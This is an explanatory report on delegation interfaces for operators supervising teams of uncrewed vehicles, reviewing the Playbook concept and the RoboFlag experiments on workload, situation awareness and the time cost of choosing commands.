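# Experiments on how much to delegate to teams of uncrewed vehicles, and what it costs the operator

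## What delegation to uncrewed vehicles means and how workload is measured

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, ground robot or boat with no person aboard. People still have to direct it, and for a long time each vehicle needed several of them. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) wrote in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* that the uncrewed aircraft then flying over Afghanistan reportedly took four to five controllers each, working largely by joystick. The American defence research agency DARPA wanted to put one person in charge of five or more combat aircraft. That person would have to delegate, because nobody can fly five aircraft by joystick at once.

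Delegation means giving a task to automation together with some authority over how to do it. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) explains the idea with a travel booking. A manager can tell an assistant "get me to Los Angeles on Monday", or dictate the booking site, the non-stop flight, the car and the hotel. The trip is the same either way, but a manager who dictates the details has done most of the thinking. If the assistant has no authority to decide anything, the manager saves no work. In 2003, a small group of researchers began using simulated robots to test how much authority to hand over and what burden doing so places on the person in charge.

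### One intruder, three ways to respond

Suppose one operator supervises six drones spread along the fence of a supply depot, and an unexpected truck drives up to the western side. The operator wants three drones to follow the truck and the other three to close the gaps.

Under waypoint control, the operator clicks on a drone and then on a point on the map, and the drone flies there. The response takes six such commands, and every time the truck turns, the three pursuing drones need new points. A play is a named, pre-programmed behaviour that one or more vehicles carry out on command. With plays, the operator selects three drones and calls "follow", then selects the other three and calls "patrol border". These two commands are enough even if the truck turns repeatedly, because following it is part of the play. A superplay starts a mix of plays across several vehicles. The operator gives one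 command, "defend", and the software determines which drones follow and which patrol.

With each step up, the operator gives fewer commands but leaves another decision to the software. Under the superplay, the operator no longer picks which drones leave the fence. The software might send one with a nearly empty battery, or the truck might be a decoy and the operator would rather have held five drones back. Correcting the mistake may then take much longer than the second it took to give the command.

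The idea of plays comes from team sports. A quarterback can coordinate the whole team by calling a play by name because every player has learned the same definition. Playbook, the interface that Miller and colleagues based on this idea, relies on a task model, a hierarchy of tasks shared by the operator and the planning software. In their example, a "ground attack" must include flying in, attacking and flying out. It may also include suppressing the enemy's air defences, for which the model contains three alternative methods. The operator can choose the top-level task and leave the rest to the planner, or move down the hierarchy and specify as much detail as seems worthwhile. Miller reported in *Delegation Architectures* that in one prototype as few as five selections could produce a workable plan for several aircraft to put an airfield out of action. The early experiments used much simpler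 plays, such as "circle the flag", so their results apply more to calling ready-made behaviours than to planning with a full task model.

### The grid of possible interfaces

Granularity is how large a piece of work one command covers, and it has two dimensions. Abstraction is the command's level in the task hierarchy, from waypoint to play to superplay. Aggregation is how many vehicles the command addresses, whether one, a chosen group or all of them. The two can vary separately, so an operator can send all six drones to a single waypoint (high aggregation, low abstraction) or have one drone patrol the border (low aggregation, high abstraction).

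Furukawa (2005), in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*, arranges abstraction and aggregation in a grid. The four rows, from bottom to top, are levels of abstraction: waypoint, play, superplay, and "selectable", in which the operator picks among the other three for each command. The four columns, from left to right, are levels of aggregation: one vehicle, a group, all vehicles, and again "selectable". The grid has fifteen cells rather than sixteen because a superplay needs more than one vehicle. It runs from waypoint control of single vehicles at the bottom left to free choice of both abstraction and aggregation at the top right. Furukawa had worked with Squire and others on a 2004 experiment that compared eight of the cells in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of robots.

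A restricted interface fixes both dimensions in advance, while a flexible interface leaves at least one of them to the operator. An interface that offers only waypoints therefore counts as flexible if the operator can send any number of robots to each, even though it has no plays to choose from. An average over all "flexible" interfaces mixes such designs with ones that let the operator choose how much to automate.

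Miller adds another dimension, authority, which is how far the automation may act without asking. His scale has seven levels. At the top, the software acts and need not report. Lower down, it acts unless the supervisor overrides it, submits a plan and waits for approval, only recommends, or only watches and criticises the human's own plan. At the bottom, it has no authority. Two drones could run the same "follow" play but place very different workloads on the operator if one had to ask permission at each step. Miller concedes that the versions of Playbook built by then had largely held authority constant, and the grid leaves it out.

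### Fixed, adaptive and adaptable automation

Systems also differ in who can change the division of labour during a mission. In fixed automation, nobody can. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, describes this as the traditional practice, in which designers decide which functions to automate and how far. Adaptable automation lets the operator change the level. Taylor's example is an aircraft's autopilot, which the pilot can adjust at any time. In adaptive automation, the system makes the change, so it needs a trigger. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists the possible triggers: critical events, the operator's performance, the operator's physiology, a model of the operator's thinking, or a combination of these. In the depot, an adaptive system might switch the fence drones to "patrol border" by itself once the operator's responses slowed down.

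The literature does not use "adaptive" and "adaptable" consistently. Miller's 2005 title calls delegation an architecture for *adaptive* automation, yet with Playbook the operator moves up and down the task hierarchy, which makes it adaptable in the sense used here. The difference matters for workload because an adaptable system leaves the decision to change levels with an operator who may already be busy. An adaptive system removes that decision but makes changes the operator did not ask for.

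### The trade-off hypothesis and its rival

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, gave the main theoretical argument for delegation. They proposed that three quantities trade off against one another: the operator's workload, the unpredictability of the automation to the operator, and the competence of the whole human-machine system, meaning its ability to do the right thing across a range of circumstances. Handling many different situations well requires many decisions, which either add to the operator's workload or, if the software makes them, leave the operator unable to foresee every move. Workload and unpredictability can be lowered together only by accepting a less competent system. For example, a drone that can only hover over one spot is easy to run and predictable, but it cannot pursue a truck.

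Even a superplay that works exactly as its programmers intended can be unpredictable in this sense, because it can surprise the person who called it. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, later argued that if automation is to save any mental work, then in most circumstances people cannot know everything it is doing and why.

The designer of a restricted interface picks one point in this trade-off for every situation the operator will meet. Delegation lets the operator pick the point and change it a minute later, for example by ordering "defend" while the fence is quiet, then setting waypoints for a single drone when something odd turns up. Flexible interfaces should therefore beat restricted ones, most clearly where situations vary or the plays sometimes fail. Miller and colleagues had already listed the expected benefits in 2002: better situation awareness, better judgement about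 when to use automation, more balanced workload, greater acceptance, better overall performance, and better physical and mental health. They attributed most of these to the operator staying engaged in making and reviewing the plan. A simulator session could not establish the claim about health.

The prediction is plausible because a fully flexible interface lets an operator do everything a restricted one allows. The extra options should therefore never hurt, provided that the operator chooses well and that choosing takes no time or effort. Neither condition is guaranteed. To choose well, the operator has to know in advance which plays will fail in which situations, and Miller himself lists knowledge of the subordinate's limits among the requirements of delegation. Choosing also takes time and effort. This report uses "decision overhead" to mean the time and effort spent deciding how to command,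 as distinct from giving the command.

The rival prediction is that decision overhead cancels the benefit, especially when the operator is already busy. Furukawa simulated the operator to try to show that this could happen. His model divided the work into recognising the state of the game, deciding and acting, drew the duration of each step from a probability distribution, and added up the load on the operator's visual, auditory, cognitive, motor and speech resources. For each of the eight RoboFlag interfaces, he ran the model a thousand times with four robots and a thousand times with eight, simulating sixty seconds of play each time. The results depended mostly on two assumptions. The first was that operators would have to correct the robots more often under waypoint control than under plays, and more often under plays than under superplays. For interfaces with selectable aggregation, he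 set these probabilities at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 with four robots and doubled them with eight. The second was that decisions would take longer when the interface offered more options.

The simulated workload was high for the fully flexible interface, particularly with eight robots, much as human players had rated it. Furukawa took this as support for the view that the burden of managing a flexible interface had cancelled its benefit in the larger team. This is weaker support than it seems, because the model assumed that deciding among more options takes longer, so it was almost bound to produce some penalty for flexibility. The simulated workload was also much too low for the interfaces that command all robots at once, and Furukawa improved the match by changing the intervention probabilities after he had seen the discrepancy. The simulation does show that a decision overhead of plausible size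 would be enough to produce the pattern, but finding out whether operators actually incur that overhead requires measuring it in people.

Both predictions can be right, under different circumstances. Flexibility helps when the gain from a better-suited command exceeds the overhead of choosing it. The gain should grow when events are varied and when the available plays suit some of them badly. The overhead should matter more when events come quickly or when the operator has had little practice. Proponents of delegation have also considered the rival prediction. Parasuraman and Miller (2006) warned in *Delegation Interfaces for Human Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that automation can raise workload and training requirements and impair situation awareness.

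### Workload, awareness and the failure to check

Workload is the mental demand of the work relative to the operator's capacity. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* notes that skill and training raise capacity over the long run while fatigue lowers it, so six drones that overload a novice can bore an expert.

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In the depot, this means seeing the truck, recognising that it is heading for the gap in the fence, and expecting it to arrive before the nearest drone does. An operator can lose awareness at either end of the abstraction scale. Someone who steers one drone by waypoints may know a lot about that drone but little about the other five. Someone who has called a superplay has time to look at all six but may not do so.

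Complacency is checking automation too little because it usually works. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) finds that it arises when an operator has several things to do and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as is normal for a person operating six drones. Automation bias is a related failure in which people follow the automation's advice instead of weighing it against other information they have. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separated the two by the kind of error the automation made after a long run of correct performance, with wrong advice triggering automation bias and missing advice revealing complacency. An operator shows automation bias if the depot's software labels the truck a friendly delivery and the operator accepts the label although the schedule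 shows no delivery. It is complacency if the software raises no alarm and the operator never looks west.

### What researchers measure, and what each measure misses

The most direct measures are whether the mission succeeded (the team captured the flag or caught the truck) and how long it took. A commander would care about both, but neither measures the operator's effort, and an operator may keep performance steady for quite a while by working harder. Both also depend on the quality of the particular plays. A badly programmed "patrol border" play will make delegation look bad when the fault is in that play's code.

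A secondary task is used to estimate the operator's spare capacity. For example, the operator answers radio calls or watches a gauge while running the vehicles, and slower or missed responses suggest that the vehicles are taking more of the operator's attention. But people can shift effort between the two tasks as they please. A spoken secondary task may also compete very little with a main task that is mostly visual, in which case it won't detect a real overload.

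Most of the studies measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, usually after each run. It is easy to administer and detects strain that doesn't show in performance scores. But a single rating after the run averages nine calm minutes and one frantic minute into a moderate score, and it cannot separate the effort of choosing a command from the effort of giving it. Researchers need timed records of what operators did to make that distinction.

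Records of behaviour can also mislead. In *Multimodal control of sensors on multiple simulated unmanned vehicles*, novices checked targets with one, two, three or five simulated vehicles. Their NASA-TLX workload ratings responded most to the increase from one vehicle to three, but those who used a gamepad tended to issue fewer commands as the number of vehicles rose. Using the number of commands to measure their workload would have suggested that extra vehicles made the job easier.

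For situation awareness there are two common instruments, and they do not measure the same thing. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, SART, asks participants to rate the demand on their attention, the attention they had available and their understanding of the situation. The usual score is

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply),

where supply is the available attention. Demand enters with a minus sign, so a hectic mission lowers the score even if the operator knew where every drone was, and SART ends up partly measuring workload a second time. It has a more basic weakness too: people who never noticed the truck do not know that they missed it, and may rate their understanding highly.

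The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests knowledge directly. The experimenter freezes the simulation at unpredictable moments, blanks the screen and asks questions such as where drone four is or which drone will reach the fence first, then checks the answers against the simulator's record. This avoids the problem with self-rating, but the freezes interrupt the work and are rarely possible with real aircraft in the air. The questions also cover only what the experimenter thought to ask, and operators score lower if they sensibly leave a detail on the display and look it up when they need it.

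Many of the experiments use a within-subject design, in which every participant uses every interface. Comparing each person's results across interfaces largely removes the effect of differences in talent. However, practice carries over from one interface to the next, so experimenters have to vary the order. The results often show an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, flexible interfaces helped RoboFlag players when they had four robots but not when they had eight.

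## The RoboFlag experiments: manual control, fixed plays and free choice

A team wins RoboFlag by sending a robot into the other side's territory, finding the flag and returning to its own base. *Experimental Demonstrations of Semi-Autonomous Control*, by Campbell, D'Andrea and colleagues, describes how their group at Cornell University built the game around the robots of its RoboCup team, which had won the international robot soccer championship in four of the previous five years. Two cameras track coloured dots on top of the robots, and a central computer enforces the rules and radios commands to each robot. The group also wrote a simulator with the same controls and speed as the physical game, and used simulated robots for the delegation experiments.

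The game's operator faces several of the difficulties of supervising real vehicles, including an adversary, incomplete information and delays. The robots can also surprise their own operator, which Miller and Parasuraman treat as one of the drawbacks of delegation. Campbell and colleagues write that the upper layers of such control software carry out an operator's tasks "successfully, but not predictably". Experimenters can change one condition, such as the type of sensor, and run the same mission again.

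### The field and the commands

Each team starts in a home zone and guards a flag in a defence zone. A robot can travel 30 metres before it has to go home to refuel, and it detects only what is inside its cone of vision. The operator therefore has to divide a limited team between attack and defence, monitor several fuel levels and guess the opponent's plan from partial sightings.

*Enhancing RoboFlag Users' Situational Awareness* (Shankar, Jin and colleagues, 2004) lists the commands in version 2.0 of the game. "Circle offense" and "decoy and attack" are plays for capturing the opponent's flag. On defence, "guard position" assigns a robot to an area, "patrol" has it guard the centre line, and "chaser" has it look for and pursue the nearest opponents. The "destination" command is ordinary waypoint control. Two more commands stop a robot or send it home.

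An operator can start a play like "chaser" and leave it alone as long as it suits the situation. But because the play pursues whichever opponent is nearest, one decoy could draw the robot away while another opponent heads for the flag. An operator with waypoint control can ignore the decoy and put the robot in the real attacker's path. Researchers call automation brittle when it works well in the conditions its programmers planned for and badly just outside them. Brittleness is the main reason to let operators mix plays with waypoints, since they would have little need for manual control if plays worked in every situation.

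### The 2003 study: opponents with different styles of play

Raja Parasuraman of George Mason University, Scott Galster of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and Christopher Miller, who worked on Playbook, ran the first of these experiments in 2003. Shankar and colleagues write that it examined two factors, the enemy's style of engagement and the uncertainty of the environment.

The best plan depends on the opponent's posture, meaning whether it mainly attacks or mainly defends. If the other team keeps its robots around its own flag, guards left at home would be more useful in the attack, but if it attacks with all its robots, sending those guards forward leaves the flag undefended. Operators have to infer the opponent's posture from what their robots detect, and an uncertain environment gives them less information. Delegation ought to help in varied situations like this.

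Participants also rated their workload and situation awareness. Shankar and colleagues report no significant differences in overall awareness between the conditions. This is odd, since people would presumably know less in a more uncertain environment. Perhaps players compensated by scouting more. But the questionnaire was a version of SART, which cannot measure what players never noticed, so the result is poor evidence that uncertainty did not affect what operators knew.

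The 2003 experiment varied the opponent and the uncertainty of the environment, but every participant used the same interface, with both plays and waypoints. It could show how people with both coped with different opponents, but not whether they would have done worse with plays alone. To test that, the researchers had to remove the waypoints.

### Plays, waypoints or both

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three RoboFlag experiments in which participants supervised up to eight robots against a team of equal size. The abstract gives the direction of each result but no participant numbers, success rates, completion times or test statistics, so readers can't tell from it how much the success rate "increased".

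Experiment 1 again used an unpredictable opponent, whose posture could be either offensive or defensive. The delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened the missions. This is the earliest evidence that delegation helps against an opponent whose plan the operator cannot know beforehand, but its strength is hard to judge because the abstract does not specify what the delegation interface was compared with. Experiment 1 and the 2003 study also have such similar questions and authors that they may well share data, so it would be unwise to count them as two independent successes.

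The comparison in Experiment 2 is much clearer. Participants had plays only, waypoint control only, or both, in which case they could switch freely between them. They performed best with both, though their workload ratings rose slightly.

It is tempting to read that small rise as the price of choosing between plays and waypoints, but part of it may have a simpler cause. Steering by waypoint is more work than calling plays, so anyone who mixes the two will do more work than someone who only calls plays, even if the choice between them takes no effort at all. Suppose an operator uses waypoints for a share *s* of the mission. Without any decision overhead, the expected workload would be roughly

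*s* × (workload with waypoints only) + (1 − *s*) × (workload with plays only).

With invented ratings of 70 for waypoints and 40 for plays, and a 30% share for waypoints, the weighted average is 49. If participants rated the mixed condition at 53, that would be 13 points higher than plays only. Waypoint steering itself would account for nine of those points, so at most four could be decision overhead. A rating taken after the mission can't show this split because it measures only the total.

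### Eight interfaces, two team sizes

Experiment 3 compared eight cells of the grid to test which kind of flexibility matters. Furukawa worked on this comparison, which was first presented at a conference in 2004. Four of the interfaces were restricted and four were flexible. Participants played with four robots against four or eight against eight. The plays were "circle offense", "circle defense" and "patrol border", and the superplays were "offense", "defense" and "mixed".

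| Interface | What the operator could order | Which robots one command addressed | Type | Rated workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual waypoint | waypoints | one | restricted | higher |
| Individual play | plays | one | restricted | lower |
| All waypoint | waypoints | all | restricted | higher |
| All superplay | superplays | all | restricted | lower |
| Flexible waypoint | waypoints | operator's choice | flexible | higher |
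| Flexible play | plays | operator's choice | flexible | lower |
| Flexible superplay | superplays | operator's choice | flexible | lower |
| Fully flexible | any of the three | operator's choice | flexible | high, especially with eight robots |

With four robots, participants performed better with the flexible interfaces than with the restricted ones, but this advantage disappeared with eight. Participants also rated their workload significantly higher with eight robots than with four, and the effect of team size on workload differed between interfaces.

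Workload ratings varied more with the level of abstraction than with flexibility. Operators rated their workload higher with all three waypoint-only interfaces than with the four that offered plays or superplays at a fixed level. Both groups included interfaces that let operators choose how many robots to address and interfaces that restricted this choice, so that freedom alone did not make an interface demanding. Operators also found the work hard with the fully flexible interface, particularly with the larger team, even though plays were available. It was the only one of the eight that also let them choose between waypoints, plays and superplays.

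Three of the four "flexible" interfaces let operators choose only the number of robots, which complicates the usual summary that flexibility helps small teams and overloads the operators of large ones. If the burden of choosing between waypoints and plays had cancelled the benefit of flexibility, the loss should appear mainly in the fully flexible interface, while flexible plays and flexible superplays should have kept their lead. The difference between the two group averages cannot show whether that happened.

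### Why the advantage disappeared with eight robots

The researchers suspected that managing a flexible interface became too demanding with eight robots. The number of possible orders makes this plausible. An operator can form 15 different groups from four robots, counting single robots and the whole team, but 255 from eight. With three plays for any group and three superplays for any group of at least two, the fully flexible interface offers 78 possible orders for four robots and 1,506 for eight, not counting the choice of waypoints. No operator considers them all. A sensible operator simply decides to keep two robots on guard and attack with the rest, but a participant new to the game may not have learned that shortcut yet.

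Tests at Cornell suggest the same. Campbell and colleagues report that several operators sharing one terminal scored higher than a single operator, which they attribute to better situation awareness and command selection. If a second person improves the choice of commands, a single operator was probably not making full use of the available options.

However, in Experiment 3 the opposing team grew from four robots to eight along with the operator's team, which raised the number of possible pairs of opponents from 16 to 64. More robots may also have run low on fuel at the same time. Operators of eight robots thus had more to command and more to respond to, and either could have used up the time they needed to take advantage of the flexible interface.

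Another possibility is that operators with large teams stopped using the flexibility. In the Cornell tests, operators relied much more on automatic functions, such as sending robots home to refuel, as the vehicles became faster and more numerous. If operators have both plays and waypoints but call only plays, the flexible interface should produce results similar to the plays-only one, even if they lose no time choosing.

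The explanation also depends on which interfaces' results changed as the team grew. Suppose, again with invented figures, that operators with four robots won 80% of missions using the flexible interfaces and 60% using the restricted ones. With eight robots, the advantage would disappear if the win rate with flexible interfaces fell to 60%, which would fit the overload explanation. It would also disappear if the rate with restricted interfaces rose to 80%, perhaps because a larger team can lose a robot to a badly chosen play and still win. In that case flexibility would have become unnecessary without doing any harm.

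The advantage may not have disappeared completely. Parasuraman and colleagues write that using eight robots "eliminated" it. Furukawa uses the same word when he gives the results, but he calls the benefit "somewhat reduced" in his introduction. A statistically nonsignificant difference does not establish that two interfaces work equally well, so a smaller benefit could have gone undetected.

The screen may have added to the effort of choosing plays. Shankar and colleagues found that the play buttons in RoboFlag 2.0 were in no particular order, so operators had to search for the one they wanted during a fast game. Information about each robot sat at the bottom of the display, outside the operator's direct view. The researchers made two new versions of the display. One grouped the buttons into offence, defence and general commands and hid the settings that players rarely need. The other also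 used a robot's colour to show its fuel level and its shape to show its type of play.

Twenty-four volunteers, most of whom had never used robots, tried all three versions. On the SART scale, which runs from −5 to 13 with seven-point ratings, the original averaged 0.71 and the new versions 6.83 and 7.54. The difference is large, but everyone used the original first, for ten minutes of training, and so had some practice before trying the new versions. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that this may have skewed the results. They also did not record game scores, so it is not known whether the new versions helped people win. If even part of the improvement was real, though, some of the burden in the early RoboFlag experiments came from searching a badly arranged screen, and better design could remove that part without taking any choices away from the operator.

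### Outnumbered teams and brittle plays

In a follow-up experiment in 2005, the sizes of the two teams were no longer linked. Twelve paid participants commanded either more robots than the simulated opponent or fewer, with either a flexible or a restricted interface. Both the number of robots and the type of interface affected how well the operator and the robots performed together. The researchers again found problems with the timing of actions, which they traced to brittle automation.

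A play can be the right one and still run at the wrong moment. For example, an attacking robot might start its run at the flag just as two defenders return, because its program has no instruction to wait. An operator with waypoint control could hold the robot back for a few seconds, but one with only plays can only call a different play or stop the robot, and either may lose more time than the original mistake would have.

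The researchers attributed the benefit of flexibility to operators stepping in at such moments. If they are right, operators should struggle most when they have only plays, especially in a small team, where one robot wasted on a bad play is a quarter of the force. This fits the earlier finding that, when the two teams were equal in strength, operators with fewer robots had greater difficulty if they could use only automation. It also makes it more likely that the restricted interfaces at least partly caught up in the larger team, and that overload was not the full explanation.

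Mission results cannot confirm this explanation, because operators might do better with both forms of control for other reasons. Some may prefer to steer and do it well, and others may pay closer attention because they have something to do. To confirm it, researchers would have to show from the record of commands that operators switched to waypoints shortly after a play began to fail, and that the missions in which they did so went better than similar missions in which they did not. Researchers could also improve the timing of the plays. If operators use manual control to make up for poor timing, this change should shrink the advantage of having it, but an advantage that comes from closer attention should remain.

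The follow-up also leaves open the practical question of whether flexibility helped outnumbered teams more than larger ones. This cannot be determined from the overall effects of team size and interface. An outnumbered operator has fewer robots to look after and a strong reason to intervene, since each robot matters more, while an operator with more robots than the opponent can let some plays fail.

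### Whether flexibility beat the best fixed interface

Designers want to know whether a flexible interface beats the best fixed one they could build. They rarely have to choose between flexible and restricted interfaces in general. Experiment 3 compared averages over two sets of four interfaces, which can obscure how a flexible design compares with the best fixed one.

The "all waypoint" interface illustrates the problem. It sends every robot to the same point, so the team cannot attack without leaving its own flag unguarded. Hardly anyone would build such an interface for real use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that operators won 60%, 70%, 10% and 50% of their missions with the four restricted interfaces, where the 10% is for "all waypoint", and 60%, 68%, 62% and 66% with the flexible ones. The restricted interfaces would average 47.5% and the flexible ones 64%, even though the best of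 the eight is a restricted one.

The experiment did contain fairer comparisons, and their results would be much more useful to a designer than the difference between the two averages. "All superplay" and "flexible superplay" offer the same orders and differ only in whether the operator can choose the robots. "Individual play" and "flexible play" form a similar pair. Comparing "flexible play" with the fully flexible interface would show what operators gain from also being able to change the level of abstraction.

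Experiment 2 comes closer to the practical question because it compared free choice with plays alone and with waypoints alone. Participants who had both forms of control appear to have done better than either of the other groups. The advantage over plays alone has better support, since the follow-up research also found that operators had trouble when they could use only automation. The evidence for the advantage over waypoints alone depends more on Experiment 2 itself. Neither result shows that operators need every choice in the fully flexible interface. A set of good plays with a simple manual override might capture most of the benefit, and it would give the operator much less to think about.

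The scripted opponent also limits what these comparisons can show. Its repertoire is small, and a participant who plays many missions may learn to recognise it. Plays would then look more effective than they would against a human opponent who notices a predictable patrol and goes around it. The option of manual control might be more useful against such an opponent, but the operator would have less time to use it.

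### How researchers later judged the results

The company Perceptronics Solutions (2007) cited the 2005 paper when it called the benefit of adaptive over static automation "well documented". However, the RoboFlag operators decided when to use a play, so the automation was adaptable rather than adaptive. The company also said there was little experimental research on people supervising uncrewed vehicles.

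Parasuraman, the RoboFlag experiments' lead author, was more cautious in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007). He and his co-authors called the 2005 results "preliminary evidence" that delegation can improve performance, and wrote that much more work was needed to find out whether the benefits hold under high workload and stress. They saw the main design challenge as keeping the decision overhead low.

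RoboFlag players only had to run their team. Soldiers who supervise robots also have to answer the radio and watch for nearby threats. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cite simulation and modelling studies in which such duties severely limited soldiers' ability to supervise even one uncrewed vehicle. If eight simulated robots were enough to remove the advantage of flexibility for players with no other duties, far fewer might remove it for a soldier. The number would depend on how long it takes to choose each command, which RoboFlag experiments in 2006 and 2010 were designed to measure.

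## The time and effort spent choosing a command

Workload ratings could not isolate decision overhead, so Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman recorded when players acted. In *Human control of multiple unmanned vehicles* (2006), they ran the same game and compared the pause before an action that continued the current strategy with the pause before one that changed it. If choosing takes time, the pause before a change should be longer.

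### The 2006 experiment

Twelve people took part. They commanded four, six or eight robots through five interfaces, which included waypoint control alone, plays alone and a free choice between the two. Each person played 75 trials, or five for every combination of interface and team size if the researchers divided them evenly. The players therefore had time to learn the screen, which helps because looking for unfamiliar buttons would make every choice seem to take more time and effort than it does.

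Calculating the switch cost requires only a list of actions and their times. In an invented example, a player sends one robot to attack at 10.0 seconds and a second at 11.8 seconds, then puts a third on defence at 16.4 seconds and a fourth at 18.3 seconds. The second and fourth orders repeat the strategy of the order before them, so the gaps of 1.8 and 1.9 seconds are no-switch times. The third order changes the strategy, so the gap of 4.6 seconds is a switch time. The switch cost is the average switch time of 4.6 seconds minus the average no-switch time of 1.85 seconds, which is 2.75 seconds.

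The real averages were 4.59 seconds with a switch and 1.87 seconds without one, a difference of 2.72 seconds. Moving the cursor explains little of this difference, since pointing took only about 0.6 seconds and players had to point whether they switched or not.

Switching times differed greatly between interfaces: players took 2.47 seconds under manual control, 4.40 seconds when they could choose freely, and 6.55 seconds when they had only plays. Players with free choice switched faster than those with only plays, even though they had more options.

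The averages alone don't show whether having a choice of commands slowed players down, because the free-choice figure combines waypoint and play switches in unknown proportions. Suppose each kind of switch took as long as it did when it was the only kind available. If players made 53% of their switches with waypoints and the rest with plays, the expected average would be about 4.4 seconds, the same as the observed figure, and having the choice would have added no time. If they made 80% with waypoints, the expected average would be 3.3 seconds, and the other 1.1 seconds could be decision overhead. At 30%, free choice would have saved them almost a second per switch.

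Missions were shorter with manual control alone than with plays alone. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, add that having a choice between automated sequences and waypoints shortened missions despite the switching. So if choosing took players extra time, they seem to have made it up. This agrees with the 2005 experiment in which players did best with both forms of control.

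Slow switching by operators does not necessarily explain why plays-only missions ran long, because robots carrying out a play keep moving while their operator thinks. A badly timed play could also lengthen a mission, however quickly the operator chose it.

### What a pause can contain

The players decided for themselves when to act. This makes the game resemble real supervision, but it means the pause between two actions does not measure thinking time.

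Robots keep patrolling after a player calls "patrol border", but a robot sent to a waypoint stands there until the player sends it somewhere else. The long pauses with plays may therefore have been time spent watching or resting, and the short ones with waypoints may reflect pressure to keep the robots moving. If players needed to act less often when they used plays, that would be enough to explain the order of the three switch times, even if the choices were equally hard.

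The comparison between switches and repeats has a different problem. People change strategy when something in the game has changed, for example when an opponent breaks through, and they first have to notice the change and work out what it means. Even a player who then decided instantly would show a long pause. A repeated order often carries out a decision already made, as when a player decides to attack with three robots and clicks three times. The comparison behind the 2.72 seconds may thus be between a new decision, plus the time taken to see the need for it, and a second or third click that needed no decision.

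Pauses can also understate how much thinking a player does. A player may plan the next order while giving the present one, and the log doesn't record that planning. An operator with too many options and too little time may also choose worse instead of more slowly, which produces short pauses and mediocre orders. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which airplane pilots under time pressure made quicker but less accurate decisions because they did not use all the available cues. In another, people who had to redirect one of several missiles often settled for one that was good enough to finish the mission.

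Switching surely impairs performance to some extent. In basic laboratory research, the experimenter dictates the next task, so waiting for a good moment plays little part, yet people are still consistently slower and make more mistakes after a switch. Chen and colleagues note some evidence that this impairment shrinks when people can prepare or receive a cue. But the usual laboratory switch is a change of rule, such as going from judging whether a digit is large or small to judging whether it is odd or even, which is very different from deciding that an attack has failed. An experimenter could isolate the time spent choosing in RoboFlag by showing every player the same frozen situation, asking for an order, and timing the answers with one, two or three kinds of order on the screen.

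### More robots, the same switch cost

Squire and Parasuraman returned to the question in *Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision* (2010), again using a simulated game of capture the flag with teams of four or eight robots. As before, players were faster to repeat an action than to switch to a different one, and they took longer to switch when the robots were highly automated. The number of robots did not affect how much longer switching took than repeating.

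The 2010 study repeats the 2006 result but does not test it independently, because it used the same game and shared one of the lead researchers. The pauses were also self-timed again, so the slower switches under high automation could partly be time when the operator had nothing urgent to do.

The result for team size is more informative. If flexible control became too demanding in the eight-interface experiment because players considered all the possible groups, each switch should take longer with eight robots. There was no detectable increase, so apparently players either didn't consider every group or did so just as quickly. There could still be a small difference, but the result counts against the idea that large teams slow down every choice.

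An operator with eight robots may be overloaded even if each choice takes no longer, because there may be twice as many choices to make.

### Furukawa's simulated operator

Furukawa simulated the eight-interface experiment and assumed that decisions take longer when there are more ways to command. With the fully flexible interface, the simulated operator first chooses a waypoint, a play or a superplay, and then how many robots should receive it.

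The model is a task network, a set of small mental and manual tasks joined by the paths an operator can take from one to the next. Furukawa made each task small enough that the operator could plausibly use the same mental resources throughout. The model also includes some chance that the robots will need correcting, which adds work. For example, the operator might call a superplay and then see that it does not suit the situation.

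With four robots, he set the chance of a correction a quarter lower for interfaces that command all robots at once than for those with selectable groups. The values were 0.15 for waypoints, 0.075 for plays and 0.0375 for superplays. He doubled every value for eight robots except the one for superplays to all eight, which his table lists as 0.75 instead of 0.075.

The value of 0.75 is probably a misprint. At that value the simulated operator would have had to step in three times out of four, and the workload for that interface should have risen sharply, but it came out much too low. Anyone who rebuilds the model should check both values, because they differ by a factor of ten.

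Furukawa also reports that team size had a statistically significant effect on simulated workload (p < .001). This p-value is weak evidence because the people were simulated. He could have made it as small as he liked by running the program more times, and he had already doubled the chance of corrections for the larger team.

The 2006 switch times are the closest thing to a test of his assumption about longer decisions, and they do not support it, since players with a free choice switched faster than players with plays alone. The test is weak, for the reasons already given about pauses, but it suggests that the number of options is a poor guide to how long people deliberate. What each order commits the operator to may matter more. An operator loses only a few seconds to a wrong waypoint and has little reason to deliberate over it, whereas a play may run for a long time and deserves some thought.

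### When a choice pays for itself

How much decision overhead is acceptable depends on what the operator gains from choosing. Suppose there is one play that usually works. The operator can call it at once or first take a moment to consider whether waypoints would do better. Let *p* be the chance that the play is a misfit, *L* the time the misfit would lose, and *c* the added choosing time. Considering the alternative pays on average when

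*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose *c* is one second and *L* is twelve seconds, both invented values. The break-even chance of a misfit is then one in twelve, or about 8%. If the play misfits 20% of the time, the operator spends one second per order to save an average of 2.4 seconds. At 5%, the average saving is only 0.6 seconds, so the operator would do better to call the play without thinking. If *c* is the whole 2006 switch cost of 2.72 seconds, which is a pessimistic assumption, the break-even chance rises to 23%.

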